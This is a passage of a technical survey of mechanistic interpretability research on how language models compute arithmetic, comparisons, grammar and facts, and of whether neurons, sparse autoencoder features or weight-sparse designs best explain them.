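| The neuron is active because | 85 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum is between 88 and 97 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One number is even and the other is odd | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The last digits are 6 and 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The first neuron raises ten numbers, the second raises all odd numbers and the third raises all numbers ending in 5. Only 95 gets a contribution from all three. If we ablate the second neuron, 95 still leads by 2. If we ablate the third instead, 95 ties with 89, 91, 93 and 97.

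To classify the real neurons, the team compared the prompts that activated each neuron most with the prompts that fit a given rule. A neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 60%, and 91% of the top neurons followed at least one. The model's accuracy started at 95%. Ablating all the neurons for one rule lowered it by 29% on average on problems that fit the rule, and by less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because neurons for other rules still promoted the right answer.

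The circuit as a whole has a faithfulness of 0.96, but this doesn't mean that it solves 96% of the problems. Instead of a logit difference, Nikankin and colleagues put the right answer's logit, as a fraction of the highest logit, into the faithfulness formula:

$$\text{NL} = \frac{\text{logit}(\text{right answer})}{\max_w \text{logit}(w)}$$

Suppose the circuit gives the right answer a logit of 19 and a wrong one 20. The circuit gets the problem wrong, but its NL is 0.95. If NL is 1 for the full model and 0.5 with every component ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is still 0.9.

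The model's mistakes do not seem to come from a shortage of heuristics. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong completions, more heuristic neurons applied to the wrong ones, but their total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower than for the right ones.

### Two paths to one sum

The neurons in Gemma-2B overlap in a similar way on the prompt "7+2=". Feed-forward layer 16 favours 9 by a wide margin, although no single neuron favours it strongly. One neuron separates odd digits from even ones, another raises 7, a third lowers it, and the contributions of two more rise and fall like a wave from 0 to 9. Together, their contributions peak at 9. But contributions on one prompt don't reveal what activates the neurons.

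Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the earlier steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They used a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the feed-forward layers with a few active features at a time, and followed the connections between features as the model completed "36+59=". In one path, which estimates the size of the answer, a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. In the other, which finds the last digit, a feature for 6 plus 9 activates one for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths favour 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the steps the team traced.

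The 6-plus-9 feature is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Suppressing the feature had a weak direct effect on the output but a strong indirect one, so direct logit attribution would understate its importance.

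Direct shares can even support the wrong number. On a line of code that multiplies (4 + 5) by 3, the features for 4 + 5 directly raise the score of "9", although the right completion is "27". The same features also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

### Is this an algorithm?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes two camps in this research. One finds evidence of an algorithm, often based on periodic representations of numbers, and the other finds a bag of heuristics. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* gives an example of a periodic method. To add 6 and 8, a model can add their remainders for several divisors in parallel. Dividing by 5 leaves remainders of 1 and 3, so the answer must leave a remainder of 4. Dividing by 10 leaves 6 and 8, which add up to 14, so the answer must end in 4. Because 4 and 24 also meet these conditions, the model needs longer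 periods or an estimate of the answer's size to identify 14.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 neurons, about 0.2% of layer 18 in a Llama model, that matter for addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Patterns with different periods activate different groups of these 28 neurons, and each group writes features with the same period as the pattern that activates it.

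A neuron with a period of 2 distinguishes odd from even numbers, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a heuristic, so the two camps may be describing some of the same neurons. Adding remainders and estimating the size would be a good algorithm if every neuron followed its rule exactly. But some of the heuristic neurons are inactive on problems that fit their rule, which is the better reason to call the method heuristic.

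### Do the same neurons solve word problems?

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as bare sums, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer. The rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. With attention and the earlier layers intact, these shared neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the models' performance on addition and subtraction.

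They then took problems that Llama-3-8B solved as code or word problems but not as bare arithmetic, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. However, the copied activations already favour the right answer, so they can correct the output whatever went wrong earlier. For example, if an attention head had brought the wrong number to the last position, the copying would have hidden that error.

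There is some reason to suspect attention, since Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which the attention connections that were enough for simple sums failed on word problems and code. The shared neurons' roles also vary somewhat across formats. Only 30.6% of these neurons followed exactly the same kinds of rule in all three, although the sets of rules overlapped considerably. The case for a general adding mechanism is therefore strongest for the late feed-forward layers and for numbers that fit in one token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads numbers digit by digit may work differently.

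### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

Researchers had already seen attention copy a number and feed-forward layers process it in a simpler task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokenizer splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the model has to supply a two-digit ending above 32. They scored it by the total probability of later years minus that of all other years:

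$$\text{score} = \sum_{y > 32} p_y - \sum_{y \le 32} p_y$$

GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over many start years. To find the circuit, the team changed the start year's ending to "01" only along chosen paths through the network. For example, changing it only on the direct path from a layer to the logits measures that layer's direct effect.

Several attention heads in the middle layers copy the start year to the last position. Their outputs favour "32", which is a wrong answer. Feed-forward layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) favour endings above 32, and layer 11 favours roughly the 50 endings after 32. Layer 8 affects the prediction mainly through the later layers. The model kept nearly 90% of its score when only the paths in the circuit carried the real start year.

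No single neuron can perform the comparison, because its value vector ranks the endings in a fixed order, while the right cutoff depends on the start year. But different neurons can be active for different start years. Together, the ten most important neurons in layer 10 produce a rough cutoff in the right place, and including more neurons sharpens it.

The circuit isn't limited to one template, but the wording that activates it doesn't always match what the sentence requires. It also handled price ranges, retaining 88.9% of the performance. However, it was active on some sentences that call for a smaller number. When a sentence gave the year something ended and left the starting year blank, GPT-2 still predicted a later year. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model used other components and repeated "32".

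### Choosing what follows "with"

Some sentences allow two grammatical continuations. Arnold and Gröbner (2025), in *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models*, wrote 100 prompts for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In one, a carpenter has a saw and a beam has a notch, and the prompt ends with "The carpenter cuts the beam with a". The word "saw" would name the instrument, and "notch" would describe the beam. Gemma named the instrument in 75% of cases, described the object in 4% and produced some other word in 21%.

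They used direct logit attribution to divide the logit difference between the two words among the model's 208 attention heads. One head in the first layer consistently favoured the instrument. Most feed-forward layers showed no consistent preference. A few neurons in the first feed-forward layer showed one, but their contributions were about a tenth as large as those of the heads.

Multiplying the head's value vectors by negative numbers reduced instruments to 33% and raised descriptions to 36%, leaving 31% for other words. The head can influence the choice, but it probably doesn't work out the grammar, because a head in the first layer reads only the tokens' embeddings, before any layer has combined them. It can respond to the words "saw" and "notch" or to their positions, but it has no information about who is cutting what. The template also always mentions the instrument first, so the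 preference could partly reflect word order.

The study also doesn't rule out a role for feed-forward layers. Both candidate words are already in the prompt, so the model can easily solve the task by using attention to copy one of them. A feed-forward layer could also influence a later head without contributing directly to the prediction, or favour the instrument on some prompts and the description on others, so that its average contribution is zero. Ablating the feed-forward layers would test the first possibility, and looking at individual prompts would test the second.

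### A grammar circuit that shrinks during training

Feed-forward neurons have a clearer role in making a verb agree with its subject. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed this ability through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They used pairs of sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "is" and "are" respectively.

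All the models learned agreement by about step 2,000 of 143,000, but the circuit kept changing after that. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number at first, and a head in layer 13 had become the most important by step 18,000. The number of neurons needed at the subject to reach the team's threshold also tended to fall, though not steadily. It was 42 at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000.

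From the fully trained Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues extracted a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head:

1. Ten feed-forward neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns.
2. The head in layer 13 copies the subject's number to the last position, almost entirely along a single direction.
3. Eight neurons in the last two feed-forward layers adjust the verb's logits. Some raise the right form, and others lower it.

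To test the circuit, they measured the gap $G$ between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs, which was 3.48 on average. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages reduced the gap to 0.76. Replacing them with activations from the other sentence in the pair reversed the preference, to −2.29, compared with −3.48 when the whole sentence changed. This gives two scores:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 83\%$$

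"Sufficiency" here means that changing the circuit is nearly enough to change the verb. The rest of the model ran normally in both tests, so the scores don't show that 18 neurons and a head could produce the verb alone. The team left the first feed-forward layer out of the count because ablating it damages the whole model. They also left out a second head and some neurons at the preposition that carry part of the signal.

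The circuit works well beyond the template used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%, and results were similar on sentences with relative clauses. It failed on templates with an added adverb. The team extracted this small circuit from only one model, but agreement circuits also shrank during training in most of the Pythia-410M versions.

### Counting letters

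The researchers above mostly studied prompts that the model completed correctly. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examines a task on which models usually fail. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models were given prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1", while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

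Even so, linear classifiers could read the count from the vector at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy at most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The team found no attention head that specialises in moving the count there. Many heads each seem to carry a little of the information.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens on prompts that the models got wrong. They measured how much each late component widened the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right one:

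| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last feed-forward layer | 4 points | Negligible |
| Attention heads in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| Last feed-forward layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

They conclude that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it. In Llama, nearly all of the suppression comes from the last feed-forward layer, while in Qwen, attention also contributes. The pattern also appeared in versions with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in instruction-tuned models.

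The evidence for suppression is weaker than it looks. The gap can grow without the right answer losing any probability: if the wrong answer rises from 10% to 60% and the right one from 10% to 30%, the gap grows by 30 points. And because the team selected wrong completions, the gap had to be positive by the last layer. The classifiers, like a trained lens, could also have computed a count that the model never computes.

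The evidence would be more convincing if ablating the last feed-forward layer made the models count correctly more often. If the layer only adds a preference for "1", removing it might change the wrong answers without producing more right ones.

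## Is the single neuron the right unit of explanation?

In the research on arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues explained sums with the model's own neurons, while Lindsey and colleagues used features learned by a separate network. Neurons are the more obvious choice because the model already contains them and their contributions to a layer's output add up exactly. But a neuron's contribution explains little if nobody can describe what the neuron responds to. Ye and colleagues studied this in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. One of them read the ten texts that most strongly activated each of 50 random neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and found no clear pattern for 36.

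### Superposition

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled network that has few connections.

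Suppose a layer has only four neurons but needs to represent six topics. It can use a different pair of neurons for each:

| Topic | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Chess | 1 and 2 |
| Tax law | 1 and 3 |
| Volcanoes | 1 and 4 |
| Opera | 2 and 3 |
| Knitting | 2 and 4 |
| Football | 3 and 4 |

A neuron that is active for chess, tax law and volcanoes looks polysemantic, and its value vector might raise the logits of words from all three topics. A second neuron's value vector might raise the logits of words about chess, opera and knitting. When both neurons are active, chess words would get the largest total increase. Direct logit attribution would correctly measure each neuron's contribution, but neither neuron's token list would explain the prediction by itself.

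The arrangement fails when certain topics occur together. Chess and football together activate all four neurons, as do tax law and knitting, so later layers can't tell the two combinations apart. If most features are rare, such collisions are rare too, and the model gains more than it loses. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which form about 4.7 million pairs, but using anywhere near all of them would cause constant interference.

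### Replacing neurons with learned features

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the overlap. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite a model's activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = f\, W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the vector that the feature stands for. Training rewards a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ that is close to $x$ and penalises having many active features. In the four-neuron layer, a chess feature could compute

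$$f_{\text{chess}} = \text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

If active neurons have an activation of 1, this feature is 1 for chess and 0 for the other five topics. Six such features would give every topic its own unit, at least when topics occur one at a time.

An autoencoder applied to a layer's output describes that output, but not how the layer computed it. A transcoder takes the feed-forward layer's input and predicts its output, using a few active features at a time. Each feature has input and output weights, much as a neuron does, so the same multiplication gives its contribution to a logit. Ye and colleagues studied a transcoder that replaces the 9,216 neurons of one Gemma-2-2B layer with 16,384 features.

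A cross-layer transcoder extends this to the whole model. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. If several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, one cross-layer feature can replace the whole chain.

### Tracing a prediction with an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used such features to build attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). An attribution graph is a map of how active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. In outline, the method works as follows:

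1. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features, the attention weights and the normalisation scales.
2. Replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, and add whatever the transcoder missed as an error term, so that the output stays the same.
3. Hold the attention weights and scales fixed, and calculate each feature's contribution to every later feature and to the logits.
4. Remove the parts with little influence on the output, and group features that seem to play the same role.

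For two features at the same token position, where $s$ is the earlier one and $t$ the later one, the contribution that does not pass through attention is

$$A_{s \to t} = n_s\,(v_s \cdot k_t)$$

Here $v_s$ is the total that feature $s$ writes before the layer where $t$ reads, and $k_t$ holds the input weights of $t$. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the input of a "Texas" feature. With everything else frozen, the contributions from earlier features, together with the constants and error terms, add up exactly to the later feature's input.

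The error terms can be large. In the invented model with "Paris" and "Rome", the second feed-forward layer outputs (2, −0.5), which adds 2.5 to the logit difference. If a transcoder outputs (1.5, −0.25) instead, its features account for 1.75, and the remaining 0.75 comes from the error. The graph shows how much this error contributed but not what caused it.

Ye and colleagues measured how well the reconstructions match real layers. For the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a sparse autoencoder explained 69.9% of the variance in the layer's output and the transcoder explained 63.7%. An autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B explained 59.4%. The unexplained variance need not affect the next word in proportion to its size, but it is too large to assume that the features describe everything the layer does.

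Gao and colleagues raise two more objections to attribution graphs. The graphs don't fully explain why an attention head attends where it does. And the weights connecting features across all prompts are noisy, so researchers need a new graph for each prompt to get a clean circuit.

### Are learned features easier to understand?

An autoencoder has to improve on the original neurons to justify its reconstruction error. Ye and colleagues compared them with a set of standard tests for autoencoders. Sparse probing trains simple classifiers on feature activations to detect properties of a text, such as its sentiment. For the description score, a language model summarises what activates a feature, then uses the summary to predict the feature's activity on other texts. These are the results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

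| | Neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Randomly initialised transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-probing accuracy | 0.827 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Description score | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
| Units with a clear pattern, out of 50 | 14 | 15 | 27 | – |

The autoencoder beats the neurons by only 0.019 on probing, well within the paper's reported uncertainty of about 0.16. On Llama-3.1-8B the gap is 0.003. A bigger problem for both methods is that the random transformer, which has learned nothing, scores 0.798. Most of a high probing score therefore can't be evidence that a method has found what the model learned in training. Even random weights preserve some information about which words a text contains, and a word such as "excellent" indicates the sentiment.

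The neurons gain 0.029 over this baseline and the autoencoder gains 0.048. One could call the difference negligible or say that the autoencoder's gain is more than 50% larger, and the uncertainty is too large to tell which description is more accurate.

Learned features have a clearer advantage in description scores, but much of it may come from having fewer active units. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest neuron activations on each token, the neurons' score rose to 0.772, but those activations explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output.

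In the human test in the last row, the annotator didn't know which method each unit came from. Transcoder features had a clear pattern almost twice as often as neurons, though 16 of the 27 patterns were superficial, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Neurons and autoencoder features were about equally hard to interpret. With 50 units per method and one annotator, the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

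Neurons did better on a test of whether a method splits a simple concept, such as words starting with "S", among several features. Their average score was 0.000, compared with 0.025 for the transcoder and 0.087 for the autoencoder (lower is better).

### Features with no matching neuron

Ye and colleagues then compared the value vectors of the original neurons with the directions that the transcoder's features write. They counted a feature as unaligned if its cosine similarity with every value vector was below 0.3, and 66% of the features were unaligned. Only 527 features, or 3.2%, had a similarity above 0.9 with any value vector. Many unaligned features still seemed meaningful to a human reader.

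This may be because the transcoder separated concepts that the neurons mix together, or because it learned features that the layer doesn't use. Ye and colleagues say their analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, but they take the second seriously because earlier researchers found that autoencoders produce interpretable features even for transformers with random weights.

Superposition predicts a low similarity too. If a feature's output is the sum of $m$ value vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity with each one is

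$$\cos = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

A feature spread evenly over two neurons would have a similarity of 0.71 with each, and one spread evenly over twelve would have 0.29, which counts as unaligned. The 66% therefore shows that most transcoder features don't correspond to a single neuron. Testing whether they correspond to a group of neurons would require comparing them with combinations of neurons and then ablating those combinations in the real layer.

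### Choosing the right numbers inside the layer

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier circuit research underestimated neurons because it used the numbers in the feed-forward layer's output as the baseline for learned features. They instead used the neuron activations, which the layer's second matrix (the down-projection) then turns into the output vector.

Suppose only one neuron is active and its value vector is (1, 1, 1, 1). A circuit can then describe this layer with one neuron or with four output coordinates. Rotating the output so that the value vector became (2, 0, 0, 0) would reduce the four coordinates to one, and later matrices could be adjusted to undo the rotation, leaving the model's predictions unchanged. The output's coordinates are therefore largely arbitrary. The activation function rules out such a rotation for the neurons, so researchers call them a privileged basis.

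The team compared circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence templates with 40 held-out pairs each. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of layer outputs. When neurons were selected with RelP, a circuit of about 200 was nearly perfectly faithful and complete, and circuits of autoencoder features needed roughly the same number of units. The model has more than 450,000 neurons, and the circuit sizes count a neuron once for each token position where it is used.

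A circuit of 200 neurons is still not a readable explanation, because it also includes the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues pruned connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Small circuits are also compatible with superposition. In the four-neuron layer, two neurons are enough to represent chess, and a circuit for chess would correctly contain both, though neither would be specific to chess. The agreement results show that few neurons matter for one narrow task, but they don't show how those neurons behave on other text.

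### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model can first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital. Lindsey and colleagues found these two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku using transcoder features. Arora and colleagues later looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Their method kept 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next words. From these, the team picked 23 that a language model had given meaningful descriptions. They sorted them into six groups that match those in the earlier work: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

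Some labels fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un". The team also knew in advance which groups they hoped to find, and the diagram omits the other 234 neurons. Still, finding the same six groups in a different model without training a transcoder is notable.

To test the groups, the team multiplied all of a group's activations by a single number $\alpha$ and let the model continue. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Every group except "state" could change the top prediction, and the changes matched the groups' labels. However, the team chose $\alpha$ separately for each group, from a range of −4 to 4, which made it easier to find a value that worked.

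One neuron had a strong effect on its own. Neuron 8,079 in layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group, and its description mentions the word "is" in text about state capitals. On a set of 50 questions about state capitals, varying its activation between zero and twice the normal value was enough in most cases to change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the state was available inside the model as an intermediate result, since the question never names it.

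### Why nearby text often fails to explain a neuron

Researchers usually name a neuron by reading the text around the tokens where it is most active. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, tested whether the relevant words are actually nearby. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the texts that activated each one most, and divided the activation among the preceding tokens:

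$$\text{Attr}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial n_u}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $n_u$ is the neuron's activation. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. Deeper neurons depended increasingly on words further back, so a reader who sees only a short excerpt may name the wrong cause of an activation. The experiment isn't evidence for learned features over neurons, because it didn't test whether the features' activations depend more on nearby text.

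*ADAG* also replaces the manual sorting of neurons into groups. For each neuron, it records which input tokens contributed to the activation and which output tokens the neuron raised or lowered. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. To combine an input similarity $a$ with an output similarity $c$, it uses the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

Two neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects, with $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.1$, get a score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. The method replaces negative similarities with zero, so neurons with opposite effects score zero. This matters for steering because opposite effects within a group would partly cancel out.

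A language model then writes several descriptions of each group and keeps the one that best predicts the recorded contributions. For the groups in the capitals task, these descriptions predicted the effects on the output with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for descriptions written by people. For the input words, both kinds scored about 0.78. The automatic descriptions had an advantage because they were chosen for their scores on the same measure.

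The same four researchers wrote *ADAG* and the earlier paper on neuron circuits, so the agreement between the two isn't an outside replication. Ye and colleagues worked independently and also found that neurons were competitive with learned features, but they didn't test circuits.

### Training a model with very few connections

Neurons have no reconstruction error, but most are hard to describe, and learned features may not match what the model does. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this choice by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero. They trained the models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over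 many neurons.

They tested these models on 20 tasks with two possible completions, such as closing a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it stayed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

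The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value to the last position, where the sign determines which mark the model writes.

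Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, so the researchers predicted that the model would use too few brackets after a long nested list. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Predicting a new error is stronger evidence for the explanation than showing that the circuit performs the task used to find it.

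Weight-sparse models are clearer, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, and have not been able to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. On harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also do other things.

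To study ordinary dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. They call these results preliminary.

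### Outside tests of weight-sparse models

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested a model from Gao and colleagues without choosing a task first. They set one feed-forward weight to zero, collected the text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

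$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\text{CE}_{\varnothing} - \text{CE}_0}$$

$\text{CE}_0$ is the model's prediction loss with the weight intact, $\text{CE}_{\varnothing}$ is the loss with the weight removed, and $\text{CE}_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss 0.002 above the original, the recovery is 0.8. For a good rule, restoring the weight everywhere else must also recover little of the loss. Otherwise, a rule that applied almost everywhere would pass.

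On new text, 15.0% of the sparse model's nonzero weights had a rule that reliably passed. A fairer comparison is between two models that Drori trained with the same architecture and data. In these, 9.6% of weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. So sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe, but in both sparse models at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no such rule.

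Drori also replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues, but argues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) that the extracted circuits may not reflect the model's "true computations". Any method that searches for a small circuit able to perform a task has this risk, because the circuit might perform the task differently from the full model. The bracket prediction is reassuring because Gao and colleagues confirmed it on the full model.

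### Restricting what a feed-forward layer can do

*MemoryLLM* makes a feed-forward layer readable by limiting its input. Every such layer receives the embedding of the current token instead of the residual stream:

$$x^{\text{next}} = x + \text{Attention}(x) + \text{FFN}(x_0)$$

The layer's output then depends only on the current token, so the layer can't carry out the process that Meng and colleagues described for facts. At "Tower", it adds the same vector whether the text is about the Eiffel Tower or another tower, and at "is", it adds the same vector for France as for Italy, so attention has to distinguish these cases.

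The 737-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 22.08 on web text, compared with 19.73 for a standard model of the same size. Its designers, a team at Apple, narrowed the gap by letting part of each feed-forward layer read the residual stream again, but this also makes that part depend on context again.

They then halved the feed-forward outputs in a larger version to see which tasks depend on them. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 70%, while scores on several reasoning tests fell by less than 5%. The team takes this as evidence that feed-forward layers mainly store knowledge. However, accuracy on one of the reasoning tests had little room to fall, because it started at only 52% and guessing between the test's two choices would score about 50%.

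Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, keeps the context but restricts each hidden unit to a simple logical operation. The layer computes two sets of numbers between 0 and 1 and combines them:

$$A = \sigma(x W_a), \quad B = \sigma(x W_b), \qquad h = [\,A \odot B,\; A \odot (1 - B)\,]$$

The first half of $h$ means "A and B", and the second half means "A and not B". With $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.8$, the two values are 0.72 and 0.18.

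To make the numbers easy to read, training pushes each one, $v$, towards 0 or 1 by penalising $v(1 - v)$. With only this penalty, many detectors became constants. The average penalty equals

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \text{var}(v)$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $v$. A detector that is 1 on a tenth of all tokens and 0 elsewhere has a penalty of zero, and so does one that is always 0. Oskin therefore added a term that requires each detector to vary. In the resulting model, 78% of the feed-forward detectors and 50% of those in attention were close to 0 or 1 and also depended on the context.

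In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin explains one prediction in these units. Given Dickens's line about "the best of times", cut off just before "worst", the model predicts the missing word. Oskin traces this prediction to a detector for superlatives combined with one for negation.

Oskin reports roughly the same language quality as a standard model, although one attention design had worse perplexity on a test of predicting a passage's last word. The attention experiments used models with 125 million parameters and a single training run for each design, so small losses in quality could have gone unnoticed. Both papers have one author, who also designed the models, and the claim of roughly equal quality needs an independent test on larger models.

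Oskin finds that some detectors with values near 0 and 1 still respond to unrelated things, and that abstract concepts are spread over many units, increasingly so in deeper layers. The restricted design makes clear which operation a unit performs, but researchers still have to work out what its inputs mean.

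## What do the weight matrices themselves reveal?

Researchers name Oskin's detectors, like neurons and learned features, by looking at the text that activates them. To collect that text, they have to run the model on a large sample, and they don't learn how a detector responds to anything outside it. The weights are the same on every prompt, so whatever we can read directly from them applies to every prompt. Geva and colleagues read GPT-2's value vectors this way when they compiled a list of tokens for each one. Most other weights are harder to read because they don't write to the residual stream.

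### Translating the other weights into tokens

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the token lists to the feed-forward keys and the attention matrices, mainly in GPT-2 medium. If we call GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix $E$, with one column per token, a value vector $v$ becomes the list of token scores $vE$. A neuron's key $k$ needs an extra step, because the model only compares it with the stream vector $x$. Dar and colleagues insert a matrix $E'$ that undoes $E$, so that $EE'$ is the identity:

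$$x \cdot k = x\,(E E')\,k^\top = (xE)\,(E' k^\top)$$

The factor $xE$ is the logit lens reading of the stream, without normalisation. The factor $E'k^\top$ contains one weight per token, which determines how much that token's score contributes to the neuron's input. If the weights for "coffee" and "tea" are large, a stream vector that already favours those words will tend to activate the neuron. The same step turns a head's query and key matrices into a table of which tokens attend to which.

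In practice, Dar and colleagues replace $E'$ with the transpose of $E$, because people read only the top of a list of 50,000 tokens, and with the usual exact inverse those top entries represent the original vector poorly. The equation no longer holds exactly with the transpose, and the method also ignores normalisation and constant terms.

The lists still reflect some of what a model has learned. When the team trained GPT-2 further on the sentiment of film reviews and translated only the changes in its weights into words, the top words expressed opinions about films. They also used the vocabulary to connect part of a trained sentiment classifier to a model that had never learned the task. In 30% of cases, the combination reached 70% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

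We can't tell from a key's list which inputs activate the neuron, as Avrahamy and colleagues found with Gemma. The stream vector in a middle layer contains information that doesn't correspond to any obvious token, such as the position in the text or the task the prompt sets.

### A table from token to token

For an attention head, Elhage and colleagues multiplied four matrices together:

$$T = W_E\, W_V W_O\, W_U$$

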